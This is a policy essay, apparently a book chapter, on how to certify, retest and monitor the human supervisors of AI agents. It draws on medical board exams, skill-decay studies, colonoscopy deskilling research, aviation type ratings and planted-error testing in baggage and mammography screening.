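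Medical boards were involved in much of this research and have an interest in its results. Gray and several of the co-authors worked for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs and charges for the exam they studied. The American Board of Surgery presents the work by Kopp and colleagues as its own study, and the anaesthesiology board supplied the exam records for the third. Research without the boards would be difficult because they hold the data, and a death within seven days is hard to misreport. But a board has less reason to pursue a study that might show its exam to be pointless, so independent researchers should be able to repeat the analyses.

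### A rollout that could reveal the effect

FINRA could have tested whether registering the developers of trading algorithms made markets safer by applying the requirement to half the firms, chosen by lottery, a year before the rest, but it rejected even a pilot. A regulator that introduces a credential for AI supervisors can make this comparison only before everyone has to hold the credential, because afterward there will be no uncredentialed supervisors to compare with.

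Seymour and colleagues suggest using the move to earlier FLS certification in this way. The change could take three years, and researchers could compare trainees who certify early with those who certify late. However, the hospitals that move first may have the keenest teachers, and trainees who volunteer early may be the most able. Deciding by lottery who certifies early would remove this problem. Surgeons have accepted a lottery before, in a national randomised trial of rules on trainees' working hours.

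In health insurance, a regulator might recruit 40 claims offices that use similar agents and randomly assign them to four groups of ten. Each group would start requiring the credential at a different time.

| Offices | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Not required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Group B | Not required | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
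| Group C | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Group D | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

If a supplier improves the agent in month 10, errors will fall in all four groups. In a before-and-after study, that improvement would look like an effect of the credential. Comparing group A with the groups still waiting would avoid this mistake. The staggered start is also practical, because examiners could not test everyone in the same week.

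The lottery should assign offices rather than individual supervisors. People in one office share a queue, advise each other and take over each other's claims, so a certified supervisor could affect an uncertified colleague's results. Researchers would also have to count every claim the office handles, including those that go to temporary staff after someone fails the test. If they counted only the supervisors who passed, they would again be comparing people who qualified with people who did not.

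Independent experts could measure results by reviewing a random sample of the refusals each office approved, without knowing whether the credential was required there. They should also check how many sound decisions supervisors blocked and how long claimants waited.

The study would require a manageable amount of review. Suppose 2% of approved refusals are wrongful and the credential would reduce this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a simple comparison of offices with and without the requirement, experts would have to review about 10,800 files in each group. At five minutes per file, that is 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Files from the same office tend to be similar, which might double the number of files needed, and the staggered schedule would need its own calculation. But the review would still take little work compared with testing a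 whole industry for years without knowing whether the test helps.

This design measures the effect of the whole requirement, including the studying, the exclusion of people who fail and any change in workload. To separate these effects, the regulator could give some offices the same course and practice cases without a pass mark. If those offices improved as much as the offices with the full credential, the training would explain the improvement, and nobody would need to lose a job for failing the exam. Other offices could spend the same money on extra supervisors, which would test the credential against the strongest alternative its critics have proposed.

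## How fast tested skill fades

In the staggered trial just described, a claims supervisor could pass the test in month 7 and still be working under the same certificate in month 30. By then she may have forgotten some of what the test measured, or her employer may have replaced the agent. How long a certificate should last depends on how quickly supervisors forget and how quickly employers replace agents.

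### Why people lose skills they do not use

Repetition makes a skill partly automatic, so people can use it under pressure without working out each step. When they stop practising, they have to reconstruct the steps from memory, which takes longer and leads to more mistakes. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to perform a task. A novice chef may have memorised a difficult recipe and still be unable to cook it in a busy kitchen. A claims supervisor needs to know both what the policy excludes and how to trace a suspicious refusal back through the file.

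The standard older estimate of skill decay comes from Winfred Arthur and colleagues, who in 1998 pooled results from 53 articles. The average loss grew from almost nothing right after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without using the skill. People lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks scored for accuracy than on tasks scored for speed.

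*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports, many with longer gaps between training and retest. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations with each additional month without use, and speed by 0.06. Over a year, the loss in accuracy is nearly one standard deviation, which would put an average performer at about the 17th percentile of people fresh from training. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after 13 months. A manager who watches how quickly a supervisor clears her queue might therefore be late to notice a decline in her accuracy.

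The analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as flying or stitching, while a claims supervisor mostly reads and judges, so it would be a mistake to make certificates expire after 6.5 months on this evidence. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results on knowledge and skill from research relevant to workplace training and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. For gaps longer than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap.

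How fast skill fades may also depend on the type of task, its complexity and occasional chances to practise, according to the 2025 analysis. A complicated procedure has more steps to forget, and some may make sense only in the right order. Overlearning (practising well beyond the first correct performance) may slow the loss, though researchers disagree about how much.

### Life support, first aid and heart ultrasound

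Medical researchers have often retested people on emergency skills they seldom use. *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator* (Bomholt, Krogh and colleagues, 2019) followed Danish volunteers who did not work in health care as they learned to resuscitate a dummy and use a defibrillator. Immediately after the course, 57 to 59% passed the test, depending on the teaching method. Three months later, 11% of the 129 who came back passed.

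Passing required performing all 17 steps adequately. The average number of adequate steps fell only from about 16 to 13.5, but under an all-or-nothing rule, a modest loss of skill can sharply reduce the pass rate. If people got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, 42% would complete all 17. At 79%, only 2% would. The real pass rates were higher because people who do well on one step tend to do well on others, but they also fell steeply. A board that automatically failed AI supervisors for any one serious lapse should expect a similar drop in pass rates at retest, even if skill had declined only modestly.

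*Low Frequency, High Complexity* (Ablordeppey, Terian and colleagues, 2025) followed seven American emergency physicians learning to image the heart with an ultrasound probe in the gullet. They trained on a simulator for four months, continuing after they had mastered the skill, and all reached the full score of 32. The pandemic then stopped them from using the skill for six months. When the instructor retested them without warning, they averaged 19 out of 32, a loss of 41%. A month later, with that retest as their only practice, they were still 19% below full marks.

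Their loss was much smaller on the three views that guidelines recommend for cardiac arrest, at 26% and then 8%. They could still obtain those three images, but had mainly forgotten the names of the views and how to describe the probe settings. The percentages are rough because there were seven people, and one instructor both taught and scored them.

*First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* (Anderson, Gaetz and Masse, 2011) seems at first to show the opposite pattern. The researchers tested 257 Canadians paid by their employers to give first aid, using a written exam and a staged choking victim in a wheelchair. They report in the summary that knowledge did not decline significantly with time since training, but several physical skills did. For example, 62% of those trained in the past month opened the airway correctly, compared with 29% of those trained more than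 three years earlier.

Anderson and colleagues report that time since certification accounted for 26% of the variation in exam scores, and they write that knowledge declined. But they tested each person only once, so differences between groups trained at different times may not come from forgetting. For example, only 14% of people trained in the past month placed their hands correctly for abdominal thrusts, compared with 80% of those trained three to six months earlier. Many of the recent trainees had probably never learned to do it properly.

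The form of the test may explain why the first-aiders in Canada seemed to retain their knowledge but the ultrasound physicians did not. The first-aiders only had to recognise the right answer on a multiple-choice exam, while the physicians had to recall names and settings. A supervisor of AI agents also has to think of the right question to ask without a list of options, so a multiple-choice retest could miss much of the decline in her skill.

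The most reassuring result comes from Slovenian volunteers, mostly firefighters, who answer emergency calls for cardiac arrests. Goričan, Šorgo and Strnad (2026), in *Preservation of Basic Life Support Competencies Among Certified First Responders*, found no significant decline in their competence a year after certification.

| People retested | Time since training | Measure | After training | At the retest |
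|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129 Danish laypeople | 3 months | Share who did all 17 steps adequately | 57–59% | 11% |
| The same people | 3 months | Average number of adequate steps | About 16 | About 13.5 |
| 7 American emergency physicians | 6 months | Average score out of 32 | 32 | 19 |
| 97 Slovenian responders | 1 year | Median score out of 55 | 53 | 53 |

Scoring explains part of the difference, because the Slovenian examiners awarded points for each step and a single slip lowered the total only slightly. But the Danes' average also fell by about a sixth, so scoring cannot explain all of it. The Slovenians had taken a ten-hour course and belonged to an organised emergency service, which may have given them more practice and more reason to remember. They also took the retest when renewing their licences and could have revised for it, whereas the ultrasound physicians had no warning.

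Selection may matter even more, because Goričan and colleagues tested 342 people after the first course but obtained usable results from only 97 of them a year later. Some of the others did not attend the renewal course and may have forgotten more. Even among the 97, the 25th-percentile score fell from 52 to 50, and the overall change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The study is decent evidence that the effects of good initial training can last a year for people who stay involved, but it does not show that they last that long for everyone who passes.

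An AI supervisor can become less competent in three ways that call for different remedies. She can forget how to intervene, lose her professional expertise because the AI now does that work, or have outdated knowledge because her employer has replaced the agent she learned to supervise.

### Forgetting how to intervene

How much practice a supervisor gets depends on the kind of intervention. If an insurer's agent wrongly refuses one claim in 500 and its supervisor reviews 300 claims a day, she sees about three wrongful refusals a week. This gives her regular practice at spotting them, though she may never learn which ones she missed. But she might go years without having to shut down an agent that is sending hundreds of wrong letters.

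Emergency shutdown is the part of her job most like resuscitation, because it is rare and its steps must be done in order and under pressure. Medicine's rough timescale is therefore a reasonable guide, which means expecting a noticeable loss of skill within three to twelve months unless the initial training was thorough. The 41% figure and the 11% pass rate depend too much on the particular procedure and scoring to apply here.

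The Slovenian study also included 140 responders with five to ten years' experience. Those who had attended no cardiac arrests since their last certification had a median score of 49, compared with 52 for those who had attended at least one. Attending real arrests may have kept responders' skills fresh, or the less active responders may have been less keen. But only 28 responders had attended none, and attendance explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

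People do not reliably notice that they have forgotten a skill. In the Danish study, 97 to 98% of participants still felt capable of giving life support after three months, when only 11% could pass the test. A deployer that relies on supervisors to ask for a refresher may therefore miss those who need one.

Good design can reduce how much people have to remember. All 129 Danes switched on the defibrillator and followed its instructions, but only about 57% adequately checked the victim's breathing at the start, when no machine was guiding them. An emergency stop for an AI agent could likewise guide the supervisor through the next steps, such as revoking the agent's payment rights and finding the letters it had already sent.

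When faults are rare, people need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm, so a supervisor can miss more faults without having forgotten how to find them. A refresher course would do little for a supervisor who has only stopped expecting faults.

### Losing the expertise that the AI replaces

An insurance claims handler who no longer decides claims herself may lose the knowledge she needs to check an agent's decisions. The closest measurements of this effect come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor inspects.

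In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Zhou (2025) describes the study's design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, continued to do some procedures without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

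A fall this large within three months would be worrying, but the study compared different patients at different times. After AI was introduced, a larger share of the patients were men, who have adenomas more often. That should have raised the detection rate, but other differences could have lowered it. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure as before.

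*Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (Hospital + Healthcare, 2025) puts the detection rate with the AI switched on at 25.3%, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautioned against attributing the decline to AI alone.

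The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign that behaviour had really changed. They also said the decline was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance alone would tend to produce this difference between centres, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

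Critics also disputed what the decline would mean if it were real. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reallocate their skill, spending less effort on scanning for adenomas and more on exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe if the hospital does not preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

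Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
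|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so their loss could have been nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

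Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in other procedures, and that the effect fades once doctors stop using it. One possible mechanism is that doctors move their eyes around the screen less when they expect the software to mark growths. If this is right, the Norwegian result should do little to reassure an insurer, because supervisors will keep working with the agent.

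However, the Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years of continued AI use. One hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and researchers compared 2,356 procedures that used it with 2,356 that did not, on similar patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas at the start kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 doctors and was not randomised. Ordinary improvement over the three years could again have masked a loss.

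Using AI during training may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies.

Together, these studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is unlikely, but that a smaller or temporary loss is quite possible. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of American physicians in one survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but their worry, like the Danes' confidence, is not a good measure of skill.

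Supervisors of an insurer's AI claims agent could lose more skill than the colonoscopy doctors did, because they practise much less of the original work. The colonoscopy software only marks places on the screen, while the doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove. An AI claims agent reads the file, applies the policy and proposes a decision. The insurer should therefore not assume that its supervisors will lose the same six percentage points as the doctors, or that they will lose nothing.

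Some lost skills are no longer needed. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon and hospital executive Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole surgery could not open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. A claims handler who forgets how to calculate depreciation by hand may never need to do it again. But she needs to remember which treatments a policy covers for as long as her approval is supposed to be a safeguard, because otherwise she cannot catch the agent's mistakes about coverage.

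### When the agent changes

Tested skill can also become obsolete when the agent changes, even if the person forgets nothing. Medical studies don't measure how fast this happens, which depends on how often suppliers release new models and deployers adopt them. The large AI companies often release a new model within months of the last one. Few deployers will adopt every new model, and a cautious one can keep an old model for as long as its supplier allows. Even so, a two-year certificate could outlast several versions of the agent its holder supervises.

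Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of familiar kinds of fault and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that each update replaces 30% of the agent's kinds of fault with new ones, and that she gets no further training but forgets nothing.

| Updates since her test | Kinds of fault she knows | Share of the agent's faults she catches | Her score if she repeats the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
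| 1 | 70% | 68% | 80% |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 24% | 50% | 80% |

The figures are invented, but they show why retesting her on the original cases would reveal nothing. They also show why a fixed expiry date is a poor fit. Her ability drops on the day of an update and stays level between updates, so she should be retested when the deployer changes the model.

Even if the agent improves, more errors may get through as her skill fades. Suppose the original agent makes 10 errors per 1,000 claims and she catches 80% of them, so two get through. If the version four updates later makes only five errors but she catches half, 2.5 get through. She also gets less practice at intervening when the agent makes fewer errors. Her outdated knowledge may cause false alarms too. If she learned that the agent often mistakes slow leaks for storm damage, she may keep opening those files after the supplier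 has fixed the fault.

Knowledge of insurance and the habit of looking for evidence that could prove the agent wrong should survive an update much better than knowledge of one agent's weaknesses. A credential for these more durable abilities could last longer, with a short check on the agent's current faults after each major change.

### Measurements that medicine cannot supply

To decide how long a credential should stay valid, a regulator needs to track people who supervise agents in practice. Researchers could test the same supervisors when they qualify and again after three, six and twelve months, without warning and with new cases of equal difficulty. The cases should include enough sound agent decisions to show whether supervisors who miss more errors have become worse at telling good decisions from bad or just more reluctant to object.

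Each retest should contain some faults from the agent the supervisor trained on and some from the current one. If she does worse on the old faults than she used to, she has forgotten something. If she does as well as ever on the old faults but worse than newly trained colleagues on the new ones, her knowledge is out of date.

She should also decide some claims with the agent switched off, to show whether she is losing her knowledge of insurance. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains why these claims have to be comparable to the ones she handles with the agent. People tend to get more help from AI on hard cases, so in a simple comparison, poor results caused by hard cases could look like an effect of the AI. A group of handlers who still decide claims themselves would help to show how much supervisors would have changed without the agent.

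Researchers would have to keep track of people who leave or skip a retest, since the main weakness of the Slovenian study was that it lost most of its original group. They would not need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of faults caught, a simple comparison needs about 290 faulty cases at each test, or 15 supervisors with 20 faults each. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, 50 supervisors would be safer, and a single large insurer could still supply that many.

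## Recertification and testing during live work

Until someone does such a study, a regulator won't know how fast supervisors' skills fade, but it will still have to decide how they renew their credentials. It could choose from several methods that detect different problems: making supervisors repeat the exam every few years, giving them short, frequent tests, retesting them whenever the agent changes, or having employers insert known errors into their daily work.

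| Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exam every few years | Knowledge or skill that has fallen below the pass mark | Anything that goes wrong between exams, and losses that a month's revision hides |
| Short assessment every few weeks or months | Gradual forgetting, while it is still easy to correct | Carelessness in ordinary work, because people know when they are taking a test |
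| Retest after a change to the agent | Ignorance of the new agent's errors and powers | Forgetting while the agent stays the same |
| Known errors planted in live work | Missed errors under the real workload and on the real screen | Kinds of error that nobody thought of planting |

### The doctors' revolt

American doctors have argued about periodic exams for half a century. Specialists used to keep their certificates for life. ABIM, the internal medicine board, at first made recertification voluntary. Kempen, an opponent of compulsory renewal, reports in *Maintenance of Certification* (2013) that the number of doctors who took it up fell from 3,355 in 1974 to 1,403 in 1986. In 1990 the board started issuing certificates that expired after ten years, but doctors who already had lifetime certificates kept them. In 2000 the boards' umbrella organisation made all 24 specialty boards adopt the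 ten-year limit, and the renewal programme became known as Maintenance of Certification.

ABIM expected older doctors to renew voluntarily once renewal became normal. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, looked up 161 leaders of the profession who held lifetime certificates, including members of ABIM's board and of its first task force on recertification. Only 15 had renewed in internal medicine. About 75% of doctors who had to renew did not start until the ninth year of their ten-year certificates. A claims supervisor with a five-year certificate would probably also put off studying until the last few months, and her exam result would then be weak evidence of how well she worked in year three.

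In 2012 doctors in Ohio defeated a plan to add a similar requirement for renewing state licences. A larger revolt followed in 2014, when ABIM added annual fees, more frequent assessments and educational modules. Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, describe petitions with more than 22,000 signatures. Doctors complained about the time and expense and doubted that the programme helped patients. Critics also objected that the exam forbade doctors to look anything up, although good doctors do so at work.

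In February 2015 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) apologised and suspended some of the new requirements. Critics had already founded a rival, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), which renews certificates without an exam. In 2022 ABIM introduced the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as an alternative to its ten-year exam. Doctors receive 30 questions every quarter for five years, may consult references, and usually learn straight away whether they answered correctly.

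### Whether renewal improves care

Peri and Eisenberg write that 16 of 33 studies linked Maintenance of Certification with better outcomes, while 14 found no association and three found a negative one. These numbers match a 2002 review in *Academic Medicine* by Sharp and colleagues, which examined whether doctors were certified at all, not whether they had renewed. According to Roswell Park's *Is Board Certification Overrated?*, none of the studies in the review measured how long ago a doctor had certified, so the count can't show whether renewal works. Its value as evidence for certification itself is also disputed, since *Does specialty board certification influence clinical outcomes?* re-examined the data and found no credible link between certification and outcomes.

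The 1990 exemption allows a better comparison, because doctors who certified in 1989 never have to renew, while otherwise similar doctors who certified in 1991 do. Peri and Eisenberg know of no tangible evidence that the exempt doctors give worse care. A study at Veterans Affairs medical centres found no difference in care between doctors with lifetime certificates and those with time-limited ones. In another study, the renewal requirement did not reduce hospital admissions for conditions that good outpatient care can often prevent.

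These results make a large benefit from renewal every ten years unlikely, but the studies could have missed a small one, and they predate the quarterly questions. However, Peri and Eisenberg also cite a review of 39 studies in which the programme appeared to improve doctors' knowledge and behaviour. David Cohen, who reviewed the research in NBPAS's *MOC Journal Club* (2018), judged it mixed and the benefits modest where they existed. The only randomised trial he read was largely negative. NBPAS competes with the established boards, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the boards have an interest in the opposite one.

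Pressure on hospitals seems to have achieved more than certification. Buscemi and colleagues report that after the organisation that accredits American hospitals introduced standard performance measures in 2002, the share of heart attack patients who received aspirin on admission rose from 78% to 93% within two years. The improvement came from the hospitals that had started lowest. None of the certification studies they reviewed found an effect of that size. A regulator who wants fewer wrongful refusals might likewise achieve more by measuring each insurer's refusals than by re-examining its staff.

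The figures for the quarterly questions are more impressive. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) summarises a study of more than 260,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients treated by more than 4,000 doctors. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, a difference of about four deaths per 1,000 admissions. They were also 5% less likely to return to hospital within seven days.

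The difference in deaths is about as large as the one for initial exam scores, so a short open-book assessment seems to identify much the same differences between doctors as a long exam. But the study did not include doctors who were free to skip the assessment, and the deaths came before the assessment. The study therefore supports using the score, for instance to decide which supervisors of AI agents need more training. Justifying the renewal requirement would take evidence that patients do better when their doctors face it, and the comparisons with exempt doctors have not shown that.

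### Fifteen minutes every four weeks

Frequent assessment may also help because each test is practice. In *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 35 German ambulance staff to two training schedules. After a two-hour introduction, one group practised a simulated resuscitation for 10 to 15 minutes every four weeks and received brief feedback. The other group had a single full day of training.

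Both groups averaged just under 4 out of 5 at the start. Twelve months later, the group that practised every four weeks averaged 4.7 and the other group 4.2. The difference was largest for leadership, communication and decision-making, at 4.8 against 3.9. The group that practised more often also started chest compressions sooner, after 13 seconds rather than 18. It probably spent fewer hours training in total.

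The comparison favours the frequent group in two ways. Its members had practised within the past few weeks, while the others had taken their course a year before. This is reasonable, because a patient's heart may stop in the twelfth month, when the skills of people on an annual schedule are weakest. The second advantage is harder to defend, because the frequent group had practised the scenario used in the final test, and part of its lead may come from knowing what would happen next. The participants also worked in pairs, so the trial produced fewer than 35 independent results.

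Practice can also improve performance in training without improving it at work. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* (Gugelmin-Almeida, Tobase and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies of retraining in child resuscitation and found general support for short, regular sessions. In one of the studies, 253 hospital staff practised every three months. Their scores in the sessions improved, but the depth of their chest compressions in real emergencies did not.

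Employers should schedule the practice. In another study from the review, 920 hospital staff could practise for two minutes whenever they liked. They averaged about two sessions each over four months, and a leaderboard did not increase that number.

An insurer could test each claims supervisor for 15 minutes a month on a few new staged claims, and every few months run a drill in shutting down the agent instead.

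### What pilots do when the aircraft changes

An exam every ten years or a quiz every month won't help much if the insurer switches to a different AI agent the next day. Aviation deals with this problem through type ratings. An American pilot needs a separate rating for each type of large or jet-powered aircraft. A pilot qualified on the Airbus A320 must train for the Boeing 777 and pass a practical test, usually in a simulator, before flying it.

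Closely related aircraft models share a type rating, so a pilot who moves between the A319, A320 and A321 learns only the differences. The FAA grades these differences on a scale from A to E. At level A, reading about the change is enough. The middle levels require computer lessons or practice on training equipment. At level E, pilots need to train in a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and the new model normally gets its own type rating. Airline pilots also take regular checks even if their aircraft hasn't changed, because they can forget what they learned.

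The system depends on someone correctly judging how large the difference is. Boeing's 737 MAX shared a type rating with earlier 737s, and the FAA at first let pilots of the earlier models switch to it after a short computer course. The course did not explain a new automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. The automatic system contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the difference, because simulator training costs airlines money. The FAA made simulator training compulsory before the aircraft returned to service.

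Suppliers of AI agents have the same reason to call a new model a minor update, and deployers the same reason to believe them. A rule for agents should therefore depend on what the change does, whatever the supplier calls it.

| Change to a claims agent | What its supervisor should do first |
|---|---|
| A new model makes the same kinds of error as the old one | Read a short note |
| A new model makes new kinds of error, such as confusing policy dates | Practise on claims that contain them and pass a short test |
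| The agent gains a permission, such as sending refusal letters without approval | Practise stopping it and reversing its actions |
| The agent gets a new task, such as hospital bills instead of household claims | Pass the full test for the new field |

Removing an approval point should count as granting a new permission, because it lets the agent act without approval it previously needed. When an agent's permissions or task change, the person who configures it should also have to show that the new limits work, for example by running the agent through scripted situations before launch.

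The deployer can run a new model on old claims with known answers to find out whether it makes new kinds of error. If an error occurs once in 500 claims, the deployer needs about 1,500 claims for a 95% chance of seeing it. It should keep the results so that inspectors can check whether a short note to its supervisors was enough. It also needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before replacing the model, so that it knows when a retest is due.

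### False bombs in real luggage

The other methods test people who know they are taking a test. Many airports also test security officers during ordinary work, with a system called threat image projection. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's luggage, records whether the officer reports it, and gives the officer feedback.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require threat image projection, which shows officers false threats during live screening. At many airports under EU rules, officers who catch too few of them must take extra training and pass an image test before they can return to screening, so a poor score in live work does not by itself end their careers.

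Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats, but they would probably catch fewer real ones. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The officers judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

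Still, officers who catch more false threats also do better on a separate certification test, so the score helps show who is better at the job, even though it exaggerates how good they all are. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions a 95% miss rate among baggage screeners in undercover tests at American airports. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, not only the X-ray screen, so the result is not directly comparable with the 88% hit rate. But an airport that relied on that hit rate as proof of security would be making a serious mistake.

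### Known cancers in a hospital's queue

In a similar test in breast cancer screening, described in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a session of about three hours and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in live work.

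They also raised fewer false alarms in live work, at 20% against 27%, though this difference could be due to chance. The formula given earlier yields a sensitivity of 2.2 in live work and 3.0 in the session. Other research suggests that rarity mainly makes people less willing to raise an alarm, but these radiologists may also have become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This may be because people look at fewer parts of an image when targets are rare, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. A test with many cancer cases would have made these radiologists look much better than they were in their ordinary work.

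The planted cases gave a good estimate for the department but a very poor one for each radiologist, who saw about eight on average, about four of them cancers. Someone who catches 70% of cancers in the long run would miss at least two out of four about 35% of the time.

Getting enough cases from real patients is also hard. *Look how far we have come* explains that audits of live screening can take several years to show how well one reader performs. Many countries therefore use test sets as well. All breast-screening readers in Britain must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that offers a set of 60 cases twice a year, according to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023). Each set contains far more cancers than a reader would meet in 60 ordinary cases.

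Scores on PERFORMS correlate only weakly with real cancer detection (0.18 among 452 readers in England). The 56 readers flagged as weak found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others, but many flagged readers do better than many unflagged ones. The correlation is weak partly because of luck, since a reader who examines 1,500 women a year finds only about a dozen cancers.

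*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers before and after they started using test sets. Those who found more cancers in the sets tended to improve more in real screening. But so did those who raised more false alarms in the sets, which suggests that some of them had simply become more willing to call women back for further tests.

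### Whether planted errors make people more alert

Planting errors makes errors less rare, so it might improve performance as well as measure it. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this with young adults who searched computer images for letters or for shapes that resembled tumours. Planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. To keep the workload about the same, the researchers compared one searcher who had planted targets with two who worked independently without them. With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a trial in real clinics.

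Another approach is to give people a short burst of frequent targets with feedback. In one series of experiments, this was the only remedy that helped people find rare targets, although it too increased false alarms. Chen and Howe cite two later studies, of cervical cancer screeners and baggage screeners, in which bursts also improved sensitivity. But the effect wears off after a few dozen images. A claims supervisor who started her day with ten faulty claims might be more alert only until mid-morning.

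An insurer that copied the 44% in daily work would nearly double the number of claims its supervisors have to review. Insurers should plant errors mainly to find out how many their supervisors miss, and should not expect this to make them much better at the job.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in the work that supervisors of AI agents review, and suggest that a supervisor who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. These responses suit a single miss, because even a good supervisor misses some planted errors. Suppose she reviews 300 claims a day, including one wrongful refusal planted by her employer. If she catches 80% of them in the long run, her score will usually fall between 60% and 95% over a month with 20 planted refusals, and between 73% and 87% over six months with 120. Her employer could reasonably talk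 to her after a bad month, but should wait for several months of results before questioning her credential.

The employer should also plant some sound decisions that look suspicious, so that it can count her false alarms.

A planted error must not hurt anyone if the supervisor misses it. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of the official results. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report. An insurer should invent the claimant and never alter a real person's claim. Its software should block any letter or payment on a planted claim, whatever the supervisor decides, and the insurer should test that block before planting the first claim.

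In a hospital, testing supervisors with invented patients can harm real ones. If an agent appears to order a tenfold overdose, a pharmacist may spend ten minutes on the phone about it while a real patient waits for medicine. Simulating a runaway agent on the live system would be worse, because a competent supervisor would shut it down, which would also stop real orders. The hospital should run that drill on a copy of the system.

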